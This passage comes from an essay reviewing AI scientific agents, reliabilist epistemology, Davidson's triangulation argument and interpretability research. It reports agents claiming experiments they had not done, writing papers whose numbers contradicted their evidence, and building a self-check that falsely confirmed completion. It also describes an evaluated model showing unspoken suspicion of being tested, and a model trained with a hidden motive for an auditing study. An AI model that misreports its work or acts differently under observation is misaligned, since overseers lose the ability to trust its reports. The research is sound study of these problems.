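| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Correct, and responded to both changes | 39% | 69% |

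The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, and usually followed the evidence when they had no expectations about the answer. This makes prior knowledge the main explanation for their earlier failures to follow the evidence, but doesn't show that they weighed that knowledge properly. In most runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, where they had less reason to suspect a faulty file.

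A scientist who suspects an error only when the data contradict her expectations will miss errors that support them. Surprising results deserve more scrutiny, but a scientist who suspects an error should check for it or at least warn readers. This matters most in new research, where confident expectations are more likely to be wrong than they are on questions with published answers.

Following the evidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a problem with artificial data, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. Zhang and Li then swapped the groups, which changed the true value to −2.40, and the agent's estimate changed to −1.87. The estimate changed sign, as it should have, but it was off by 0.53 both times.

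### Newer agents and whole papers

Agents might do better on questions with no published answer to remember. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents attempt 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists chose directions for follow-up research that they believed nobody had published, and set the conditions a good paper had to meet. Each agent had to run the computational experiments and write the paper.

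None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. In 85 of them, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 included claims of work that the agent had not completed. Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then wrote a program to check that all the experiments were finished. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, but this was not independent evidence, because the program took its list from the same schedule.

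The age of the models makes a difference. None of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted its evidence, and 11 passed every test of integrity. Six of the other agents produced no paper that passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have been lenient with its own work, but the gap is large. The grading was also strict, since one unmet condition was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity conditions and 84% of the scientists' other requirements. Its failures were mostly incomplete or inadequate research, and much less often false reports of the evidence.

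### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents lose track of their evidence, developers can require them to keep a record. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a July 2026 protocol that does this. An agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability, which it can change only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability is at least 80%, or as refuted once it is 20% or less. The register keeps every entry, so a person can later see which result led the agent to change a probability.

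The protocol was tested on questions about which crystal structures a simulation program favours and why. In one case, an agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50%, lowered it to 14% after running tests, and looked for other explanations. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicitly revising its beliefs.

This comparison, with three runs of each agent, shows that agents record their beliefs when they have a tool for it. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare how often the agents' conclusions were correct. The agents also certified their own evidence, and every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up as supported. The researchers point out that either the agents gave high probabilities only to good hypotheses or they didn't test the hypotheses they favoured hard enough.

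*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such methods improve results. Its agents had to discover the laws of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. Each agent kept several rival hypotheses as causal models, which are sets of equations that describe what affects what and can be run on a computer. It chose the experiment for which the models' predictions differed most, recorded those predictions beforehand, and revised the models that failed. It rejected any revision that contradicted earlier results.

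In one world, the agent first proposed a force that weakened in simple proportion to distance. This predicted too strong a force at middle distances, so the agent added a term that made the force fade faster. A later correction removed the remaining errors at short range, and the agent arrived at the true law.

With this method, GPT-5.5's first-attempt success rate rose from 7% to 56%, and the model needed fewer experiments. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the average score for the agent's explanation of each world.

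| Method | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 52% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48% |
| Causal models, with experiments chosen at random | 47% |
| Causal models, rewritten freely | 71% |
| Full method | 75% |

The agents improved when their hypotheses made definite predictions and they chose experiments that could tell those hypotheses apart, but writing hypotheses down did not help by itself. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a similar system, which fixes the predictions of rival hypotheses before each test and never rewrites an entry in its record of evidence.

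One model can also pass an explicit hypothesis to another. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, solved none of the physics worlds by itself but solved 40% on its first attempt when given the causal models GPT-5.6 Sol had developed. In these simulations, experiments were easy to run and there was a true law to find, so the gains may be smaller in a real laboratory. Even so, the gains are strong evidence against the idea that separate hypotheses and tests help only human minds, since GPT-5.5 did far better with them than without them.

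### Discoveries without disciplined reasoning

AI systems have nevertheless made discoveries, some of them without scientific reasoning in the usual sense. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a neural network on records of whether each of about 2,300 molecules stopped *E. coli* bacteria from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 other compounds, with no explanation for the ranking. Laboratory tests of the most promising ones led to halicin, an antibiotic that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice. Teams of language-model agents have since designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory experiments validated them.

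Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. In 2025 it found a way to multiply certain tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. AI systems have also proved difficult theorems, and a computer can often check each step of such proofs.

In all these cases, an external check could identify good answers, so the research could succeed even if most of the system's proposals were wrong. If each proposed molecule has a 1% chance of working and a laboratory tests 300 of them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will work. The process as a whole follows the evidence closely because the tests determine which proposals survive, even if the system proposing them never revises its views in response to the results.

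Careful use of evidence still reduces the number of failures in such a search. *BayesEvolve* (2026) reports that agents with explicit beliefs about which candidates were likely to be good did better on optimisation tasks than agents that relied on an archive or memory of earlier attempts. Careless reasoning matters less in routine workflows and on questions a model can answer from memory, because a reliable procedure or good recall can make up for it.

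Errors in reasoning matter more when the task is to find out why something happens. Several explanations may fit the results so far, and no automatic test can pick out the right one, so the investigator has to think of an experiment that would distinguish between them. The agents in the ion and molecule tasks had trouble designing such experiments, and Zhao and colleagues' agents improved greatly when they had a method for doing so.

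Even when a search uses an outside test, its results depend on how good the test is. Suppose the laboratory's test also passes 5% of the molecules that don't work. About 15 of the 300 molecules will then pass by mistake and only about three because they work, so most of the positive results will be false, as with the screening test for a rare disease. Someone has to notice this and find an independent way to check the molecules that passed.

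## Can a conclusion be justified if the system that reached it cannot say why?

Suppose a network like the one that picked out halicin has a long record of correctly predicting which compounds kill bacteria, and it recommends one that nobody has tested. A chemist who believes the recommendation can't explain why the compound should work, and the network can't provide an explanation either. Whether her belief is reasonable depends on what justifies a belief, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

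Internalists think a belief is justified only if the thinker can find good reasons for it by reflection. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the thinker knows nothing about the process. An AI that combined millions of weak signals could easily meet the second condition without meeting the first.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

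The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known statement of reliabilism in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains his reasoning with the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together imply a third. Arthur believes the third only because he wants it to be true. His belief isn't justified, even though he could give an excellent argument for it, so justification must depend on how a belief is formed. Wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while sight, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that this difference in reliability makes some beliefs justified and others not. He didn't say exactly how reliable a process has to be, but it must be right much more than half the time.

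The theory explains how people can be justified in believing something when they have no reasons to offer. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it, and a small child can recognise a dog without being able to explain how.

Laurence BonJour replied in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence for or against such powers in general or his own possession of one. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified, even though the belief comes from a reliable process. Keith Lehrer's example from 1990 is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp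 believes that it is 104 degrees and has no idea why. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, since he can't tell whether the thought is correct.

Goldman later suggested that such reactions come from mental lists of good and bad sources, which people build by noticing which processes have been reliable and then use to judge new beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles other supposed psychic powers that most of us distrust, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even though his power works in the story. If Goldman is right, the reaction could change with experience. Few people would have trusted a neural network's hurricane forecast in 1990, but professional forecasters now trust them.

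Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. On his view, a belief that doesn't rest on conscious inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman seems to have acquired his power suddenly, and Truetemp's device was ready-made. A neural network gets its abilities from training within a fixed design, so it is more like eyesight in this respect, though Lyons was writing about minds.

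Other philosophers combine reliability with evidence, which Beddor considers a promising way to deal with reliabilism's problems. A belief might need both a reliable source and some evidence that supports it. Norman would fail this test, but Truetemp could soon pass it by comparing his beliefs with a thermometer. Suppose a guess would come within a degree of the reading one time in ten, and a reliable sense would always do so. Three matches in a row would multiply the odds that he has such a sense by 1,000. He still couldn't say how he knew the temperature, but he would have a good reason to trust his beliefs about it.

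Reliability may not be necessary for justification either. If an evil demon gave someone illusions exactly like our experiences, her senses would be completely unreliable, but she would seem as justified in trusting them as we are in trusting ours. An AI fed convincing but false sensor data could be in the same position. It would be odd to criticise its reasoning, although nobody should rely on its conclusions.

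The philosopher Ernest Sosa accommodates both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target through skill or through luck. Someone has animal knowledge if her belief is true because of her skill, whether or not she has any view about that skill. She has reflective knowledge if she also has a well-founded view of how reliable that skill is. Norman and Truetemp could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge.

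If machines can know anything, a learned weather model might have only animal knowledge, while the forecasters who study its track record supply the reflective knowledge. A system working alone would need both kinds, because it would have to decide which of its own conclusions to act on.

### Reliable algorithms

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies reliabilism to the people who use algorithms. Under this theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. She doesn't need to be able to follow the algorithm's steps. Scientists trust microscopes in much the same way, because makers build them according to the laws of optics, trained people use them, and other laboratories can repeat the observations.

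Durán describes three kinds of sign that an algorithm is reliable. One is technical performance, such as how well a system's prognoses match the records of earlier patients. Another is a sound connection to existing scientific knowledge, including the judgment of experts in the field. The last is scrutiny by other researchers, who test the algorithm, try to replicate its results and argue about them. None of these signs guarantees reliability, and their importance varies from case to case.

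Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team using software from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Someone who thinks justification requires transparency would trace how the software connected the drug to the disease. Durán would ask how developers had built and tested the software. Clinical trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospitalized patients, which was better evidence for the drug than either approach could have provided.

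Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on the measure used for the mammogram readers, where guessing scores 0.5. Wu and Zhang concluded that law-abiding people's faces follow a "law of normality". Durán replies that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network had no information about, so its score can't justify believing that someone is a criminal.

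Durán also thinks that transparency doesn't help here, because the network's inner workings only explain how it got its score. I find this less convincing. Critics noticed that the photographs of criminals came from the police and the others from the internet, and that the people in the internet photographs seemed to be smiling slightly. Anyone who could see that the network relied on smiles would have had a strong reason to reject its conclusions. Durán mentions that a supporter of explanations could reply this way. But researchers could also have found the problem without looking inside the network, by testing it on photographs all from the same source.

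### Someone has to find out that it is reliable

Imagine two hospitals that buy diagnostic systems without testing them. One system is right 95% of the time and the other is no better than a coin toss, but the doctors at both hospitals have read similar advertisements and trust their systems equally. By Durán's definition, only the doctors with the good system are justified in believing its diagnoses, even though they checked it no more than the others checked theirs.

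A reliabilist can accept this result, just as she can accept that Norman is justified. But it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to use a system. The doctor needs evidence that the system is reliable, such as its answers for 1,000 patients whose diagnoses are already known. Durán's signs of reliability are evidence of this sort. An opaque system therefore doesn't have to give reasons for each conclusion, but the people who rely on it still need evidence they can examine and question. That evidence is about the system's record and design rather than the individual patient.

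Collecting enough evidence of a system's reliability can be hard. If a system makes a serious mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. It therefore takes about 300 tests without a mistake to rule out a rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out one in 100,000. The tests must also resemble the cases the system will face later.

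Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss a field where this question is especially difficult. Astronomers combine radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes, but there are large gaps in what the telescopes record, and many images would fit the data. Neural networks could fill in the gaps much faster than existing methods. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could rely on these networks without understanding their inner workings if the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, researchers keep track of any bias their choices introduce, and they first test the network where other methods have already given results. A network might then monitor a black hole that astronomers have already imaged, with older methods available to check any surprising result.

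Researchers trained a network on one set of simulated universes, and it could estimate the density of matter in such a universe to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different set of simulations. Its good performance on the original simulations was evidence of reliability only for universes of that kind, and nobody could easily tell what the network had learned.

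A superhuman AI would be most useful on questions that no other method can answer, and nobody could test it on those questions beforehand. A long record on easier questions is some evidence that it can be trusted on harder ones, but it doesn't rule out a failure like that of the galaxy network. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it, than for a claim about what will happen in 50 years.

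### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Users of even a well-tested system can be unsure what to believe. Suppose a doctor and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question for 1,000 patients. The doctor is right for 800 and the machine for 900, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 260 patients, and the machine is right for 180 of these, or 69%. If the doctor knows nothing else, she should accept the machine's answer whenever they disagree.

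Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that computational reliabilism seldom settles such disagreements because it is usually unclear whether the doctor or the machine is more reliable. The answer can depend on whether we compare them on all patients, on patients at one hospital or on patients with a particular disease. The machine might be right about 90% of patients overall but only 60% of young children, while the doctor is right about 80% of both. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every judgment belongs to many groups of similar judgments, the success rate differs between groups, and reliabilism doesn't specify which group counts.

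If the doctor disagreed with a colleague, she could ask for the colleague's reasons. She might discover that the colleague had relied on a blood sample she knew was mislabelled. That would settle the disagreement whatever their track records, just as learning that someone has a broken leg overrides a prediction that they will go to the cinema. An opaque system gives her no reasons to examine.

Updates make the problem worse. Developers retrain medical systems because patients, equipment and diseases change, but even a small change to the training data can alter a system's answers in unexpected ways. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't always the better one, and she can't compare the reasons behind the two. Hatherley calls this difficulty update opacity.

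An update can make a system more accurate but harder to use. Suppose the old version got 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 93, but five of the new version's errors are in cases the old one got right. Researchers measure the compatibility of two versions by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which here is 85/90, or 94%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version may now accept mistakes that the old version didn't make. Hatherley cites experiments that found such updates can sharply reduce how well people and machines perform together until the people learn when to trust the new version.

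Hospitals could do much to reduce the problem by recording each disagreement between a doctor and the system, and which turned out to be right. After a few hundred disagreements about a common disease, doctors would have a fair idea of when to defer to the system. For a rare disease, however, the system might change again before they had seen enough cases.

People also change their minds without telling their colleagues why, but Hatherley replies that they can at least explain the change when asked. This is an advantage only if their explanations are accurate, and the same question arises for AI systems that can talk about themselves.

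### How a model adds two numbers

In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. They found two paths working at the same time. One estimated the answer at around 92, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

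The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add by whatever method training happened to produce. Its explanation proved that the answer is 95 but poorly described how the model got there. This makes no difference for checking the sum, but it matters for predicting the model's mistakes. If the rough estimate had been 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 105, an answer nobody could get by forgetting to carry the 1.

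People misreport their reasons too. In a study from 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

The addition case shows that a system can reach a correct conclusion by a reliable method and still give a plausible but mistaken account of how it did so. A developer who has such a system examine its own reasoning and withdraw whatever it can't justify might therefore make it less accurate. But one sum is a small sample, and it doesn't prove that models can never explain correctly afterwards how they reached an answer. A model that writes out the schoolbook method before it answers may also really be using it.

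### Should a system give up what it cannot justify?

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, develops this worry with an imaginary AI agent looking for security flaws in software. The agent correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit one of the program's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns it, without pointing to any particular mistake, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is wrong, but the agent has good reason to accept it.

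The program's code is evidence about whether the flaw exists. The warning is higher-order evidence, or evidence about whether the agent has reasoned well. If the agent accepts the warning but still believes the flaw exists, it holds a belief that it judges to be unjustified. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will.

Most people at first think the agent should give up its belief. Some philosophers agree, because they think the warning cancels the support the code provided. Others think the agent should reject the warning, since its original reasoning was sound. Still others think it can be rational to keep both the belief and the doubt about it.

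A practical argument for giving up the belief avoids this dispute. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from inaccurate ones must follow all of them or none, and if most are accurate, it will do better by following them. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio made this kind of argument about people. She thinks people can't normally respond only to the accurate warnings, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice.

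Agolli replies that an AI agent might be able to do this. A system's internal activity may contain information about the quality of its reasoning that researchers could recover. The system may also use this information to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information may be available to the part of the system that judges whether those conclusions are justified. A system could have the information without using it, or use it without it being available to the part that judges justification.

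In Agolli's worked example, an agent is warned that 1,000 of its conclusions came from unsound reasoning. The warnings are right about 900 of them and wrong about the other 100. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each unsound one it keeps, and scores nothing for those it gives up. It scores 0 if it gives up all 1,000 and −800 if it keeps them all.

Suppose the agent has an internal signal present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. The signal's likelihood ratio is 19, which turns odds of 1 to 9 that a conclusion is sound into odds of 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones and scores 50.

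The self-assessment has no access to this signal, but it has a separate, fallible check. It accepts a conclusion if the result of that check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

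The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But if it had a veto, the agent would lose the 101 conclusions that have the signal but fail the self-assessment. Of these, 57 are sound and 44 are not, so the agent's score would fall from 50 to 37. Most of the vetoes would be mistaken because the veto affects only conclusions that a well-informed part of the system would keep.

This result is less surprising than the figure of 920 makes it seem. Most of the conclusions are unsound, so a self-assessment that rejected everything would classify 900 of them correctly. The signal alone classifies 950 correctly. When two tests answer the same yes-or-no question, the one with the better overall record must be right more often when they disagree, so a designer who compared both records would be wary of the veto. But a designer who looked only at the self-assessment's record, as seems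 natural when building a safety check, could easily make the agent worse by adding the veto.

The self-assessment is still useful for choosing which conclusions to check, even though the agent should not automatically give up conclusions that the assessment rejects. Suppose the agent wants to report its conclusions to others. Reporting a conclusion unchecked earns one point if it is sound and loses one if it is unsound. The agent can also have a conclusion checked and suppress it if it is unsound, but each check deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 140 retained conclusions unchecked scores 50, and checking all of them scores 95 − 28 = 67. The best policy is to check only the 101 that the self-assessment rejects, which scores 37 + 57 − 20.2 = 73.8.

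Agolli therefore proposes that criticism should lead to scrutiny, and that a self-assessment should be able to remove conclusions only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's choices. The agent may also have to qualify its report or postpone an irreversible action while it checks. Rewarding a system simply for agreement between its conclusions and its self-assessments would be a mistake, because it could learn to approve of everything it believed, which would make the self-assessments useless.

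When an agent's self-assessment rejects its conclusion, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In another example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries have the same number, but the company reuses its numbers. The self-assessment correctly rejects this conclusion, and the agent should give it up. From outside, this case looks the same as the one in which the agent was right about the security flaw. Designers can tell the two cases apart only by finding out how reliable the agent's conclusions and self-assessments each are when they disagree.

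Agolli acknowledges that no one has shown that any current system fits the description, but several experiments suggest that some might. Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a language model's mistakes from its internal activity. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.5 for guessing. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, predicted whether it would change that answer when someone disagreed. Jack Lindsey planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models about it, and even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time.

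The studies of mistakes and confidence concern whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. A signal of correctness would favour a true conclusion even if the model reached it through bad reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need to collect examples of good and bad reasoning, each with both true and false conclusions, give the model warnings about them, and then alter the suspected signal. If Agolli is right about a system, altering the signal should change which conclusions the system keeps but not how it assesses them.

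The best remedy, when possible, is to let the self-assessment use the missing signal alongside its own checks. If the self-assessment in the example had this signal, it would approve the 101 disputed conclusions as slightly more likely than not to be sound, and could still flag them for checking. This would give the system some of what Sosa calls reflective knowledge. The system would not need to list the reasons for its conclusions, but it would need to represent how far to trust each one, which is part of having a concept of evidence.

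### Reading a system's grounds from outside

If a system can't report its grounds accurately, researchers may be able to read them from its internal activity. Some earlier tools highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, but a study that Hatherley cites found that they can produce reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, but defends imperfect explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that scientists test them.

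Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the model. One receives the numbers at some point inside the original model and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. When the researchers applied the tool to a model completing a rhyming couplet, the description included "rabbit", the word the model would later use for its rhyme.

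The tool's translations can also include things that a model doesn't mention. In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions such as deleting important files, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, but the translations contained signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The translations therefore reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use.

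The descriptions don't prove that the model suspected a test. The copy that writes them is itself a language model, so it might notice that the situation looks artificial even if the original didn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. But they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they used other methods to corroborate their main examples. Even an accurate description shows only what information the model contains, not whether the model used it.

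Anthropic also tested the tool on a model trained to have a hidden motive, which led it to do odd things such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator with the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for one without it. This is a large improvement, but finding nothing is still very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive, because even the investigator with the tool missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

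The translations are sometimes false. In one case the tool reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many translations and try to confirm them independently. Other tools could help. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a more direct way to read the concepts a model uses in the middle of its reasoning.

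A complete account of a system's grounds for its conclusions is much further off. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains Google DeepMind's shift in 2025 away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team is concentrating on tools that developers can use soon partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less from what such models write. Translating internal activity into text has turned out to be more practical than explaining every mechanism, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

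## Does thinking at all depend on sharing the idea of a reason with others?

A network that can't give reasons for its conclusions may still be right, and its users may still be justified in trusting it. But some philosophers claim that a creature that has never communicated with anyone has no beliefs at all, and so no conclusions to be right or wrong about. If they are correct, a superhuman AI could not think without understanding the difference between truth and error, and it could not have learned that difference alone.

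### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for this in "Rational Animals" (1982). Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs the reasoning, which comes down to five steps:

1. Every thought, including a hope or a fear, depends on having beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, which means understanding that a belief can be false.
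3. To understand that, it needs the idea of a world that is the way it is whatever anyone thinks.
4. It can have this idea only if it communicates, in language, with someone else who responds to the same world.
5. So only a creature that communicates in language, or has done so, can think.

Davidson illustrates the second and third steps with a person who believes she has a coin in her pocket. If she is surprised to find the pocket empty, she realises that her earlier belief didn't match the facts.

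The fourth step relies on an analogy with surveying. An observer who stays in one spot can see which direction a tree is in but can't work out how far away it is. If she measures the direction from two spots a known distance apart, she can calculate how far away the tree is. Davidson thought that a lone thinker is similarly stuck at a single point of view, and that another speaker provides a second. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, describes two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake in front of it.

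Ludwig objects that one thinker can occupy two points of view at different times. Suppose a walker thinks she sees a man on a hillside, then comes closer and finds a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, most obviously that she saw a man. She has found a use for the idea of a false belief without talking to anyone. Ludwig adds that a second thinker needn't share a language with the first. We understand a dog's mistake when it barks up the wrong tree, and insisting that only speakers can recognise one another as thinkers assumes what Davidson set out to prove.

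The conclusion may also be too strong, even if thought requires language. Having a concept means being able to use it when the occasion arises, however one acquired it. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, concludes that Davidson shows at most that a thinker must be capable of this kind of exchange. A creature that had always lived alone might still be capable of it.

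Davidson later gave another argument that thinking requires a second person. When someone sees a cow and thinks "There's a cow", the causes of her thought include the cow, the light travelling to her eyes and the activity in her retinas, so something has to make the thought about the cow and not her retinas. Davidson answered that if two people respond to the cow and to each other, the chains of causes leading to their responses meet at the cow. But those chains also share all the causes that came before the cow. Ludwig points out that if two people exclaim at the same television news, their common causes include the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the event itself. A second person therefore rules out some candidates for what the thought is about, but still leaves more than one.

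### Creatures that have never talked

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through the argument. In a demanding sense, having the concept includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which many psychologists think children first manage at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs, so the second step is false in this sense. In a weaker sense, having the concept only requires understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Infants seem to understand this before they can speak, which makes the fourth step false. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put one toy behind a screen and then another. They looked longer if the screen came down and revealed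 only one toy.

However, longer looking is weak evidence that an infant understands error. Training a neural network also involves measuring the mismatch between prediction and outcome at every step, and this hardly shows that the network knows its beliefs can be false. Davidson must have meant more by "surprise" than such a mismatch.

Chimpanzees provide better evidence because they act on the possibility that they are wrong. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which held food, and could then take a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted this offer more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

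Chimpanzees can also respond when someone undermines their evidence. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees chose a place where they had seen food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or one with a picture of an apple glued to it. In another version, the chimpanzees chose a place because of a rattling sound, and the experimenter revealed either a leaf, which could not have made the sound, or a stone, which could have. The chimpanzees switched to the other place more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing the clear screen or the leaf (p < 0.001). The picture and the stone removed a reason without supplying a reason for anything else, as does the news that the man who calls himself Fritz is a liar.

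In Davidson's theory, the idea of error comes from other speakers, but apes seem to get it from the evidence. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews experiments in which participants looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the larger of two rewards. The researchers then turned the boxes so that lenses made the rewards look different. Apes and five-year-old children both peeked in from the top before making a final choice. When a partner pointed to the other box, children checked again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* interprets the checking as comparing the reasons for two conflicting beliefs, either of which could be wrong.

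Chimpanzees do take some account of their companions. In another experiment from the conference talk, they changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and a competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true. The effect was weaker (p = 0.043), and a chimpanzee could produce it by treating the competitor as a sign of where the food was. Disagreement may well matter more in how children learn to question themselves, but that would not show that thinking requires it.

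Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, defends a more modest reading of Davidson's argument, on which creatures without language may think but we could never confirm that they do.

### The parrot that says "That's red"

Philosophers who side with Davidson can reply that these animals reliably tell situations apart but don't judge anything. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tried to explain what judging adds to this ability. Sellars wrote in 1956 that to say someone knows something is to place her state in "the space of reasons". This means treating it as something she can justify, rather than describing what is happening in her head.

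Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, explains the idea with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as accurate as any person. But iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, rusting in some and not in others, and we don't credit it with opinions about them. According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its words. It doesn't infer that a red thing is coloured, or that it isn't green.

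In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom describes conversation as a game in which players keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. A commitment is a claim that a speaker has to stand by, along with whatever follows from it. An entitlement is her right to make the claim, which she gets from having a good enough reason. Suppose Anna tells Ben that a piece of cloth is red. She is now committed to its being coloured and can't be entitled to say that it is green. Ben asks how she knows, and she says she has just looked at it. He points out that the lamp above it is red. Anna is still committed to her claim, but she has lost her entitlement to it until she checks the cloth in daylight. For Brandom, a noise or mark counts as a claim only in a practice where people can ask for reasons in this way.

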